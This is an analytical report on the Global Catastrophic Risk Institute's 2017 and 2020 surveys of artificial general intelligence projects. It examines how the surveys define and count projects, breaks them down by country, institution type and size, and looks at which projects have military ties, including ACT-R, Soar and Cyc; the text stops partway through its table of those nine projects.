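# Who openly researches artificial general intelligence: counts by country and institution, and the share with military ties

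## What counts as an AGI project and what counts as a military tie

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains. Some companies, universities and lone programmers say they are trying to build it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to humanity as a whole, has twice tried to list all such projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Nine of the 72 had identifiable links to armed forces.

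Each of the 2020 figures depends on a definition. The count of 72 projects excludes most groups that work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The count of 37 countries includes every country where a project has a formal partner, but the projects are led from only 23. The nine projects counted as having military ties include ACT-R, a model of human cognition at Carnegie Mellon University that has received money from the US Office of Naval Research. They do not include DeepMind, although its owner, Google, held extensive American defence contracts at the time.

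People count AGI projects because their number, location and sponsors affect who can regulate them and how hard they compete. A state can regulate only projects within its jurisdiction, which is why Baum thought that a concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries could simplify policymaking. The type of institution also affects oversight, since a university's review board has no authority over a company. An armed force that funds AGI research may want it for strategic advantage, and competition among many projects may tempt developers to skimp on safety. GCRI presented its first survey as material for risk management and policy, and the categories in both surveys follow from that purpose.

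### Artificial general intelligence

The surveys define AGI broadly. Fitzgerald and colleagues borrowed a description from the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says general intelligence means pursuing varied goals and doing varied tasks in varied settings. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was narrow AI because it could do almost nothing else. A general system could still be fairly crude, though people who talk about AGI usually presume that it would be very capable.

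The surveys also counted groups that were explicitly trying to build human-level AI, which has intelligence comparable to a person's, or superintelligence, which goes far beyond it. They counted brain emulation, the reproduction of a biological brain in a computer, and so included Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain. Many of the academic entries are cognitive architectures, which are computational models of how the parts of a mind fit together.

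There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts current definitions into four families and objects to each. Some people define AGI by breadth, as the ability to do any intellectual task that a competent human can do, but ignore the resources needed to produce the results. Some define it as the ability to learn any such task, but do not specify how the learning works. Others list capabilities, such as planning, memory and social cognition, but the list is never complete. The remaining definitions posit a single mechanism from which all the capabilities would emerge, but these are still aspirations. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also objects to the everyday phrase "human-level", because humans differ widely in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine.

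According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 argument over a claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The same paper notes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to their own plans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI.

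Counting projects avoids part of this trouble, because it requires knowing only what each group is trying to do. But each company that declares AGI as its aim uses its own definition, so two companies with the same declared aim may be trying to build quite different machines.

### Projects, and why every count is a lower bound

An AGI project is a group that says it is trying to build AGI, or does research meant to produce it. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not accept a statement alone. They set aside 39 groups, most of them small companies or code repositories, that used words like "AGI" and "superintelligence" but showed little or no work on it, and they suspected that some used the words to get attention. A project could qualify without mentioning AGI in its mission statement. Tencent's AI laboratory made the list although its website named no interest in AGI. Tencent had reported that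 a game-playing agent would ultimately advance it toward AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues treated deep learning more strictly. They included a group that worked only on deep learning and related techniques only if it explicitly identified as trying to build AGI, as OpenAI and DeepMind did. There were far too many deep-learning groups to examine one by one, and they would have swamped the results. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if AGI could come from these techniques, the field would look substantially different from their picture of it. This rule is the part of their method that has aged worst, since the models that people now put forward as early AGI are deep-learning systems.

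The list also counts projects rather than organisations. Google owned both DeepMind, which is on the list, and Google Brain, which is not because it focused on narrow AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne each host two of the 72 projects. Every project counts as one, whatever its size. The smallest appear to be one person's hobby, and the largest have more than 100 full-time staff, so the number of projects in a country is a poor guide to how much work is done there.

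The surveys cover only what groups disclose, so every count is a lower bound. GCRI gave this caveat with its 2017 count of 45 projects. In the next survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely and concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Six of those had no public presence at the time, so no search could have found them, and the team guessed that a similar number might be invisible in 2020. They searched only in English, so they probably missed projects in other languages. The method cannot detect secret government or military programmes.

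The bound is probably tighter for large projects than for small ones, because nearly all the projects the 2017 survey missed were small or small-to-medium, and it seems to have included all of the largest. This applies only to declared projects, since a classified programme could be any size.

The figure of 72 is a lower bound only under the surveys' own rules, some of which raise the count. A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any visible update since the start of 2018, even if it had since closed, so Uber AI Labs is on the list although Uber shut it down during the pandemic. The count would be below 72 if it included only live projects, or if it left out simulations of a mouse brain, which some readers may not consider AGI research.

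### Lead and partner countries

A project's lead country is where its administrative or operational leadership is based. A partner country is any other country that formally takes part, through a branch office or a partner institution. The 72 projects have 23 lead countries between them (two projects gave no location), or 37 countries when partners are included. The usual summary, that the projects are "spread across 37 countries", can be misread as saying that 37 countries lead an AGI project.

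The other fourteen countries host no project leadership. They include Germany and Israel, which is surprising because both are centres of technology. Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain appear only because the Human Brain Project, a European research programme based in Lausanne, has members there. Singapore and Taiwan appear only through Graphen, an American company.

A project's lead country is the one it is led from, regardless of who owns it. DeepMind therefore counts as British, with the United States as a partner, although its parent company is American. The coding can be unstable for projects with no obvious home country. The lead country of SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI software, changed from China in the 2017 survey to the Netherlands in 2020, partly because of new coding rules and partly because of new information.

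The count of partners depends even more on judgement. Fitzgerald and colleagues generally counted a partnership only if a project's website or key documents formally recognised it, and they generally disregarded co-authorship of papers. ACT-R lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but the survey gives it no partner countries because the list mixes past and present collaborators. A looser rule would have added Mexico, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, among others. About half of the projects publish some of their source code, so people anywhere may be working on them without being counted.

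### Types of institution

Both surveys also record the kind of institution that houses each project. The 2020 survey has six categories.

| Category | Rule | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Colleges and universities, public ones included | ACT-R, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Government | A body inside a local or national government, such as a national laboratory | China Brain Project, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
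| Nonprofit | A formal nonprofit that is not academic | Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, Tokyo |
| Private corporation | A for-profit company that issues no public stock | Cyc, at the Texan company Cycorp |
| Public corporation | A for-profit company that issues public stock | DeepMind, at Google |
| None | No formal institution | Binary Neurons Network, Russia |

A "public" corporation here is one whose shares trade on a stock market, not one owned by the state. A project can have two types: OpenAI counts as both a nonprofit and a private corporation because in 2019 it set up a capped-profit company under its nonprofit parent.

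The categories classify projects by the type of institution that runs them, not by who funds them. Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan with a spin-off company, counts as academic and corporate, even though the company's customers include US Air Force, Army and Navy research laboratories. Counting only the projects in the government row would therefore badly underestimate the role of states in this research.

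### Military ties

A military tie is any identifiable link between a project and armed forces. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who call it a "military connection", gave each project one of three codes:

- **Yes**, if the project was part of a military organisation, received military funding or collaborated with a military in some other way.
- **No**, if the project stated that it did not collaborate with militaries.
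- **Unspecified**, if they could not reach a definite judgement.

They looked for evidence through keyword searches of project websites and the wider internet, and in the acknowledgements of recent papers.

A "yes" covers grants for basic research with no intended military application, as well as military work unrelated to AGI. LIDA, a cognitive architecture at the University of Memphis, counts because of an earlier program that the US Navy used to distribute jobs. Fitzgerald and colleagues chose this broad definition because they found few ties of any kind, and a narrower one would have left little to analyse.

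The standard for a "no" is correspondingly strict, and only two projects met it. They were AERA, an Icelandic project whose leader criticises military AI, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding restricts it to civil purposes. The 2017 survey had also given a "no" to projects small enough to check in full. The 2020 survey dropped this criterion as impractical, so the same evidence could lead to a "no" in 2017 and "unspecified" in 2020.

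That leaves 61 projects in the unspecified category. A search of public sources found military ties for nine of the 72 projects, or one in eight, but others may have ties that the search missed. The authors thought that many of the 61 probably had none, since they do no military work and are outside the kinds of institution, such as American universities, that tend to have such ties. This seems plausible for a hobbyist on GitHub but less so for a laboratory inside a large corporation.

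Whether those laboratories count as having military ties depends on where the project's boundary is drawn. The survey notes Google's defence contracts but treats them as unrelated to DeepMind, which it codes as unspecified. Uber AI Labs gets the same code, although Uber was working with the US Army Research Laboratory on a flying taxi. If parent companies' links counted, at least eleven projects would have military ties. The survey also applies its standard for collaboration inconsistently. Joint papers are generally not enough for it to list a country as a partner, but its evidence of a military tie for the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence in Beijing is a paper that the center's researchers wrote with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

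A code that gives the same "yes" to a research grant and a weapons contract cannot show how close a tie is. The following four grades are this text's own device and come from neither survey:

1. **Research funding.** Armed forces pay for research, or take part in it, without receiving a working system. CLARION, a cognitive architecture at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with support from the Office of Naval Research, belongs here.
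2. **Supply of general-purpose software.** Armed forces buy or license a product that the developer also sells to civilians.
3. **Deployment in operations or on classified networks.** Armed forces use the developer's system in the conduct of operations, or on networks that carry secret information.
4. **Systems built to military order, or a programme run by the military.** Cycorp's $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military fits this grade. So does DSO-CA, a project in the 2017 survey at Singapore's main defence research agency.

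A developer with several ties gets the highest grade that public evidence supports. Grades 2 and 3 will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because buyers seldom publish what they do with ordinary software. The grades measure how close a tie is, not how dangerous the work is. The job-distribution program behind LIDA's entry was for personnel administration, but it would be grade 4 if the Navy ordered it, as its funding suggests.

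## The surveys of 2017 and 2020: how many projects, in which countries and institutions

Researchers had been listing attempts at general intelligence for a decade before GCRI did so, mostly to compare designs. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite eleven technical surveys from 2007 to 2016, covering how the systems work, how far they have progressed and which approaches look promising. One of the broadest, *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), draws on 17 sources, including published surveys and online catalogues, and charts 195 cognitive architectures. It estimates the true number at about 300, with at least a third still active.

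Few of the 195 architectures were well known. ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, LIDA and a handful of others appeared in most of the sources, while the rest had only brief mentions in online catalogues. Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept 84 for closer study, each with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. They considered 49 of these active because, within the past year, someone had published on the architecture, updated its website or committed code. Samsonovich's 2010 catalogue, the previous large one, covered only 26 architectures and used descriptions that their developers submitted.

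A list of cognitive architectures is a poor substitute for a list of AGI projects. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, only a few architectures explicitly pursue AGI, among them Soar, ACT-R and LIDA. Others model a single faculty, such as attention or emotion, or do one job, such as inspecting surfaces or composing music. The review also excludes large-scale brain models, which work at a lower level than the other architectures and often have no practical application. This removed Blue Brain, one of the 195. The review discusses DeepMind but leaves it out of the 84, on the grounds that its models showed cognitive abilities only in limited domains and did not amount to a unified model of intelligence. Only about a third of the projects that Baum counted in 2017 are among the 84.

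The technical surveys were also of little use to a regulator. When GCRI announced the 2017 survey, it said that research on AGI risk, including its own, had been largely disconnected from what developers were doing. Baum spent several months on the 99-page survey, and safety researchers soon used it as a reference. In 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, cited it as an inventory of AGI projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety. The survey lists Marcus Hutter as the leader of AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. The review defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. GCRI's definition is looser, so its list includes some projects whose systems would fall well short of the review's.

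### How the surveys searched

Baum first went through eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conference series, the eleven technical surveys and two online lists of projects. He then ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, added projects he already knew about, and followed up further papers and websites he found along the way.

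Most of these sources favour people who publish papers. A start-up with a website and no publications would turn up only if a keyword search found it. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search in 2020, updated the journal and conference proceedings, and added three new sources. These were Crunchbase, a directory of companies; GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also sent a draft of the second survey to selected colleagues for suggestions. They collected most of the data between June and September 2020.

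The team then sorted the candidates, putting active projects in the main list and projects that had stopped since 2017 in a second. A third list holds 69 other notable efforts, though the team did not try to make it complete. Of these, 40 were inactive AGI projects, 29 were not working on AGI, and 15 were not doing the relevant kind of research and development (some fit more than one category). The remaining candidates were the 39 groups that used the language of AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and efforts the team thought not worth recording.

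The list of notable exclusions shows how much the count depends on the team's criteria. The team looked carefully at seven large technology companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found no AGI project at any of them. Because the survey counted deep-learning groups only if they declared AGI as their aim, this means only that none of the seven had publicly done so. Researchers in 2020 still disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, with some arguing that it was fundamentally limited and that AGI would need different algorithms.

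Brain research projects were also hard to classify. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health and Japan's Brain/MINDS programme as basic science, but included the Human Brain Project and the China Brain Project. One argument for the distinction is that Mu-Ming Poo, who leads the Chinese project, has written that learning from the brain is a promising way to build more general machine intelligence. Still, a slightly broader rule would have added one American project and one Japanese one.

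The team counted a project as active if it had any visible update within three years, so the window for 2017 began at the start of 2015. An update could be a paper, a blog post or a change to a website. It did not have to show progress toward AGI, since the work itself might be private. They dated projects using the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages and the projects' own accounts of their history. If a website went online in 2018 and stated that the project had begun in 2016, they counted the project as active in both survey years.

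This rule is more generous than the one-year test that Kotseruba and Tsotsos applied to cognitive architectures. The 2020 list therefore includes Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that ran until about 2019, and Astrum, a Canadian company that may have had no full-time staff after its founder took a job elsewhere. Baidu Research qualified because it had claimed to be working on AGI in 2018, although AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there by 2020.

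After listing the projects, the team coded each one for seven attributes: institution type, open-source code, military ties, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Some judgements are easy, such as classing the University of Southern California as an American academic institution. Deciding what counts as AGI research is much harder, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that other researchers could reach different answers from the same evidence. Their appendices cite sources for the individual judgements.

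The two surveys differ on 46 data points for projects that appear in both. Of these differences, 22 reflect changes in the projects, 18 reflect changes in the coding rules, and six are corrections of errors or oversights in the first survey. Ten of the 18 rule changes concerned size. Fitzgerald and colleagues consider this a low level of change, and it is small compared with the effect of the wider search.

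### From 45 projects to 70, and then to 72

The later team also used its new search to rebuild the list for 2017. This produced three datasets: Baum's original 45 projects, a fuller list of projects active in 2017, and the projects active in 2020. The team coded all three under the 2020 rules, so comparing Baum's list with the fuller 2017 list shows the effect of searching more widely, and comparing the fuller 2017 list with the 2020 list shows what changed over three years.

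Of Baum's 45 projects, 33 were still active in 2020 and 12 had stopped. The wider search found 25 more that had been active in 2017, which brings the total for that year to 70. Of those 25, only BasicAI, a small project, had stopped by 2020. In all, 13 of the 70 had stopped and 15 new projects had begun, so 72 were active in 2020.

The count rose from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020, but 25 of the 27 additional projects came from the change in method and only two from the passage of time. The two totals therefore don't show that the field grew by 60 per cent.

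The new sources account for most of the difference. Of the 39 projects on the 2020 list that were not on Baum's, the team found 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimate that the 2017 methods alone would have found only 13 new projects. With the 33 projects carried over from Baum's list, the total would have been 46, one more than Baum found.

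The number of projects may have grown by slightly more than two between 2017 and 2020. The 2017 total of 70 includes the six projects that had no public presence at the time. One of them, Cognitive Science & Solutions, dates its founding to 2015, but its website appears to have gone public only in 2018. The 2020 total of 72 could not include projects that would surface later. Without those six, the count rose by eight, from 64 in 2017 to 72 in 2020. If about six more projects were hidden in 2020, as the team guessed, the full count also rose by about eight, from 70 to about 78.

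There may also be an error in the other direction. The team could not search Crunchbase and GitHub as they stood in 2017, so it would have missed any project that deleted its profile before 2020. It thought there were few of these, since profiles tend to stay online after a project ends. In any case, an increase of two to eight projects in three years is modest, and classifying a few borderline entries differently could erase or double it.

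These figures suggest that Baum's search found 45 of the 64 projects visible in 2017, or roughly 70 per cent. The 2020 search was wider and presumably missed a smaller share, but both searches had the serious weakness of relying mainly on English. Adding Crunchbase and GitHub, two American sites, did little to correct this.

Almost one in five of the projects active in 2017 had stopped by 2020, though the total barely changed. Eight of the 12 that dropped off Baum's list had leaders at universities, and several ended when those leaders left their posts. Pat Langley, who led Icarus at Stanford, became a professor in Auckland. Itamar Arel left the University of Tennessee's DeSTIN for industry, and the leader of SNePS, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, retired. Maluuba, a company in Montréal, stopped being a separate project when Microsoft bought it.

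Some of the 72 projects also overlap. A research assistant at Temple University created ANSNA as a variation on NARS, the reasoning system that his supervisor leads, and the count includes both. Ben Goertzel leads both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET uses OpenCog's technology. Hutter was on leave from his university to work at DeepMind and may have paused AIXI, but AIXI and DeepMind are counted separately. There were therefore somewhat fewer than 72 independent attempts to build AGI, even under the surveys' own definition.

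### Institutions

The same three sets of data show how the mix of institutions changed.

| Institution type | Baum's 45 projects | Fuller 2017 list (70) | 2020 list (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Each column adds up to more than the number of projects because a project with two institution types counts twice. Each of the 2017 lists had three such projects, and the 2020 list had four: OpenAI, Soar, SingularityNET (a nonprofit and a private corporation) and FLOWERS (a French academic and governmental project).

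Private and public corporations together account for 17 of the projects on Baum's list, 38 on the fuller 2017 list and 45 in 2020. Of the 28 additional corporate projects, 21 came from the wider search and seven from changes between 2017 and 2020. The number of academic projects rose only from 20 to 21 with the wider search, then fell to 15 by 2020.

The corporate increase is partly due to where the team looked. Crunchbase is a directory of companies, and all 14 projects found there were private corporations. Five more corporations came from GitHub, where most of the other projects had no institution behind them. But this bias doesn't explain the whole increase, because ten of the 14 new projects that came from neither site were also private corporations. Baum's sources had evidently covered academic work better than small companies, and the new sources partly corrected this.

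The change between 2017 and 2020 is smaller but more informative, because both figures come from the same search. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the rise in private corporations may reflect what Baum called profit-R&D synergy, in which long-term work on AGI also makes money in the short term. If so, companies would have more reason to pursue AGI and to resist restrictions on it. The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation, that interest in AI of all kinds was growing. An increase of seven small companies is not enough to show which explanation is right.

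The departure of project leaders is a more likely cause of the fall in academic projects than general enthusiasm for AI, which should have raised their number. A university project built around one professor's theory may end when that professor loses interest, and Fitzgerald and colleagues expected further losses because several of the remaining leaders were relatively senior. Leaders who left a project had not necessarily given up on AGI. Claes Strannegård's project Alice in Wonderland, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, counts as inactive, but he had moved to Animats, which is on the 2020 list.

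Few projects were part of a government in either year. In 2020, only the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence were entirely within a government, both under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Many other projects received public money. The European Commission supported the Human Brain Project on a large scale, hoping that simulating a brain would help revive the European economy. Baidu received Chinese government funding for work on computer vision and biometric identification. Still, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no extensive government interest in AGI itself, as opposed to AI in general.

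Including more companies also changed which type of goal was more common among AGI projects. The surveys distinguish "humanitarian" goals, which aim to benefit humanity, from "intellectualist" goals, which aim to advance knowledge. Among Baum's 45 projects, intellectualist goals were more common, by 23 to 19. Humanitarian goals led by 33 to 28 on the fuller 2017 list and by 38 to 26 in 2020 (a project can state both). The reversal therefore came from the wider search, not from developers changing their goals. Companies tend to state humanitarian goals, as 26 of the 45 corporate projects did in 2020, while academic projects tend to state intellectualist ones, as 12 of the 15 did that year.

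The team coded only what each project said explicitly in public. Just three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. Some of the others clearly intended to sell AGI as a product.

The share of projects with open-source code follows the same pattern. On Baum's list, 25 of 45 projects (56 per cent) made source code freely available online. On the fuller 2017 list, the figure was 32 of 70 (46 per cent), because many of the added companies kept their code private. The share hardly changed by 2020, when it was 33 of 72. The drop between the two published surveys therefore reflects a later search that found more of the secretive developers, and shouldn't be read as a sign that developers became more secretive in those three years.

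### Countries

The United States led far more projects than any other country in 2020.

| Lead country | Projects |
|---|---|
| United States | 32 |
| China | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 4 |
| Australia, Canada, Russia, Switzerland | 3 each |
| India | 2 |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Iceland, Iran, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, Pakistan, Sweden, Turkey, Ukraine | 1 each |
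| No location identified | 2 |

The United States led 44 per cent of the 72 projects in 2020 and was a partner in nine others, so it had some part in 41. Baum had reported in 2017 that most projects were American. The lower share in 2020, too, came mainly from the wider search. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a decrease in American projects between 2017 and 2020, but it was small compared with the differences between the two surveys. The number of lead countries rose from 14 on Baum's list to 20 on the fuller 2017 list and 23 in 2020. With partner countries included, the figures are 30, 36 and 37.

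Within the United States, the projects were more dispersed than the AI industry as a whole. California had 13, New York four and Pennsylvania three. Ten other states and Washington, D.C. had one each, and OpenCog had no specified home state. Much of this spread came from universities. The corporate projects were mainly in Austin, New York, Portland, Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI companies tended to gather.

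Both surveys report that projects are concentrated in the United States and countries allied with it, and Baum added in 2017 that all the larger projects were in these countries. How well the claim holds depends on which countries count as allies. The United States, the other members of NATO, Australia and Japan led 49 of the 72 projects in 2020, or about two thirds. Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland, which were friendly to the United States but outside NATO at the time, led another seven. Whether Switzerland counts as an ally matters most, because it is neutral and hosted two of the four largest projects.

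The five projects led from China in 2020 were Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and He4o, a project on GitHub. Baum had found six, all small, though some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand quickly. His six included SingularityNET, which the later survey assigned to the Netherlands. On the fuller 2017 list China led five projects, the same number as in 2020, so there was no sign of growth. Searches in English are a weak test of growth, since a Chinese company or university has little reason to describe its plans in English unless it wants foreign readers to find them.

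China was also a partner in four projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe this as a decrease from three in 2017, which must be an error in either the wording or the numbers. The United States took part in six of the nine projects involving China, making the two countries the most common pair in the data. The United States also shared four projects with the United Kingdom and four with Australia.

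Fitzgerald and colleagues take the six shared projects as a sign that relations between China and the United States on AGI were more cooperative than competitive. But a branch office is enough to make a country a partner, so the projects are weaker evidence of cooperation than the word "partnership" suggests. Baidu Research, one of the six, had offices in Beijing, Shenzhen and Sunnyvale, California. AIBrain, another of the six, began in Seoul in 1997, expanded to Palo Alto in 2012 and opened in Shenzhen in 2017. A company can open a foreign office to recruit staff or win customers without cooperating with a developer from the other country.

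The same caution applies to other pairs. CommAI, an AGI project at Facebook, had partners in Canada, France, Israel and the United Kingdom. Because the tabulation also counts pairs in which both countries are partners, this one American project accounts for one of the United Kingdom's three links with France and one of its three with Israel. Switzerland had links to 18 countries, second to the United States with 21, but all 18 could come from the Human Brain Project, which operated in 19 countries including Switzerland.

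Twenty projects were multinational in 2020, compared with 18 on the fuller 2017 list. Russia led three projects, as it had in 2017, and its partnerships rose from one to two. The surveys found very little in the global South. The only African involvement was Ethiopia's partnership in OpenCog. Latin America had Drayker, a project in Brazil, and Brazil's partnership in SingularityNET. India led two projects and was a partner in two more. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only three projects in the Middle East, all involving Iran or Turkey, and seem to have left out Israel, which was a partner in three.

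### Size

The 2020 survey sorts projects into five sizes, which partly corrects for counting each project as one. The survey team judged size mainly by full-time staff but also considered part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and results. When a project did not list its staff, the team estimated the number from LinkedIn profiles.

| Size | Approximate full-time staff | Baum's 45 projects | Fuller 2017 list | 2020 list |
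|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 25 projects that Baum's search missed, only Graphen, a medium-sized American company, was larger than small-medium. So the wider search raised the number of projects by more than half but added much less to the amount of work under way. Nearly three quarters of the projects in 2020 were in the two smallest size classes. The 30 small projects would have had at most about 150 full-time staff in total, fewer than any two of the largest teams combined, which each had more than 100.

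The four large projects in 2020 were Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI. Baum's 2017 survey had named only the last three as the largest. Blue Brain joined them because the 2020 survey set numerical ranges for each size, not because the project had grown. The medium-large projects were Microsoft's AI research group and Vicarious, a company in San Francisco, and none of the six was Chinese.

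The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and they shared a research strategy. Excluding brain simulation, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review does, would leave only DeepMind, led from London, and OpenAI, led from San Francisco, in the top class.

The largest size class has no upper bound, so a project with 50 people and one with several hundred get the same label. For organisations that also did other work, the survey team tried to measure only the part concerned with AGI, which is why Baidu Research, part of one of China's largest technology companies, is listed as small-medium. The China Brain Project is listed as small, although it had several national institutions as partners. The survey team could not find a website for it in September 2020.

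Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough proxy for a project's ability to build AGI, which put a project to simulate a mouse brain in the same class as OpenAI. They warned that this proxy could mislead, because ability also depends on talent, computing power, management and whether the technical approach is sound, and experts disagreed about which approaches were promising. They also acknowledged that a small, underfunded group might build AGI first by luck.

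## Military ties in the two surveys: nine projects, seven of them American

Nine of the 72 AGI projects active in 2020 had identifiable military ties. Seven were American, and the other two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Six of the American projects were university efforts to model the human mind. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded military ties partly because Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had warned in 2009 that countries might compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance". Most of the nine ties, however, involved support for basic research.

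### Why armed forces pay for research on general cognition

The US military was paying for university research long before anyone used the term AGI. Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946, after the Navy had learned in the Second World War how much it depended on civilian scientists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) followed in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. From the 1960s DARPA was one of the main sponsors of AI research at American universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

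Much of this money pays for what the Department of Defense calls basic research, which seeks fundamental knowledge without a specific product in mind. A proposal to study human memory can qualify. The sponsor may still expect to benefit eventually. A navy, for example, has to train and assign large numbers of people and needs equipment they can operate when tired or frightened, so it has many possible uses for a good model of how people learn and make mistakes.

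LIDA, at the University of Memphis, grew out of IDA, the Navy's program for assigning jobs, which ONR and the Navy's personnel research organisation funded. The Memphis group then pursued a full model of how minds work, based on a psychological theory of consciousness.

DARPA had a more direct interest in general intelligence. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) describe its long support for systems that combine several sophisticated abilities, which they consider the key to general intelligence. The early attempts failed, and for several decades researchers mostly worked on separate abilities. DARPA tried again in the 2000s with its Grand Challenges, which led to the first self-driving cars, and with the Personalized Assistant that Learns, which produced Apple's Siri. Brachman and Gunning had both managed research at DARPA, so their history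 may be generous to the agency.

DARPA also supported several efforts that Fitzgerald and colleagues considered but left out of the 72, so the count of nine ties omits some military-funded research on general cognition. Michigan State University had two robots, Dav and SAIL, meant to learn as children do. George Mason University worked on a "self-aware" cognitive architecture in 2006 and 2007. IBM developed a brain-inspired chip, TrueNorth, under a DARPA programme for low-power computers that could scale up to the size of a biological brain. Ten American universities shared a $27 million centre for brain-inspired computing, whose intended applications included self-flying drones and personal robots.

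The same laboratories often had civilian sponsors too. Icarus, at Stanford, received money from DARPA, ONR and the National Science Foundation. Its earlier supporters included the Air Force, NASA and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. NASA and DaimlerChrysler presumably had different uses in mind from the Air Force, but all three could support the same basic research.

### Soar, from a theory of the mind to military software

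Soar shows how research of this kind can lead to a military product. John Laird of the University of Michigan leads the project, which dates from 1981. It aims to give a computer all the basic capabilities it needs to reproduce the full range of human cognition.

A program built on Soar works through a cycle of decisions. It keeps a description of its current situation, called the state. Rules in its long-term memory suggest possible actions, called operators, and the program chooses one and applies it, which changes the state. If the rules don't settle which operator to choose, Soar treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves it, and stores the answer as a new rule. The cycle is the same for every task, so a developer adapting Soar to a new one mainly has to supply new rules.

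This made Soar useful for military training. A large simulated battle needs many friendly and enemy aircraft, and having a trained person control each one is expensive. In the 1990s, Laird and his colleagues used DARPA funding to build TacAir-Soar, a program with thousands of rules about flying military missions. It could carry out a plan, communicate with human controllers and accept new orders in flight. In a 1997 exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, TacAir-Soar flew all the simulated American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours.

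Laird and others founded SoarTech to develop such applications. Its customers have included DARPA, the research laboratories of the armed services, and the civilian Department of Transportation. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that SoarTech heavily advertised military uses on its website, and judged these uses largely tactical, meaning they would improve existing military capacity in small steps rather than transform it.

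The 1997 exercise came about sixteen years after the first work on Soar. TacAir-Soar could fly missions because its developers had written rules for flying them. Soar's general design made that job easier, but the simulated pilot was not an AGI. A military sponsor that funds a general theory of cognition may therefore get something useful that is much narrower than the theory.

The survey's evidence for Soar's military tie is SoarTech's list of customers. Fitzgerald and colleagues treated the university and the company as joint leaders of the project, so they counted the company's customers. They did not count Google's defence contracts for DeepMind. Both decisions are defensible, but together they make it easier for a university project with a spin-off to qualify as having military ties than for a laboratory inside a large company.

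### The nine projects

The table lists the nine projects with the grades defined earlier, where 1 means research funding or joint research and 4 means a system built to order for the military or a programme the military runs.

| Project | Host | Lead country | Military partner | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | United States | ONR | 1 |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | United States | ONR, Army Research Institute | 1 |
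| Cyc | Cycorp | United States | US defence agencies | 4 |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | United States | ONR, Army Research Laboratory | 1 |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | United States | ONR, Navy personnel research | 4 (probable) |
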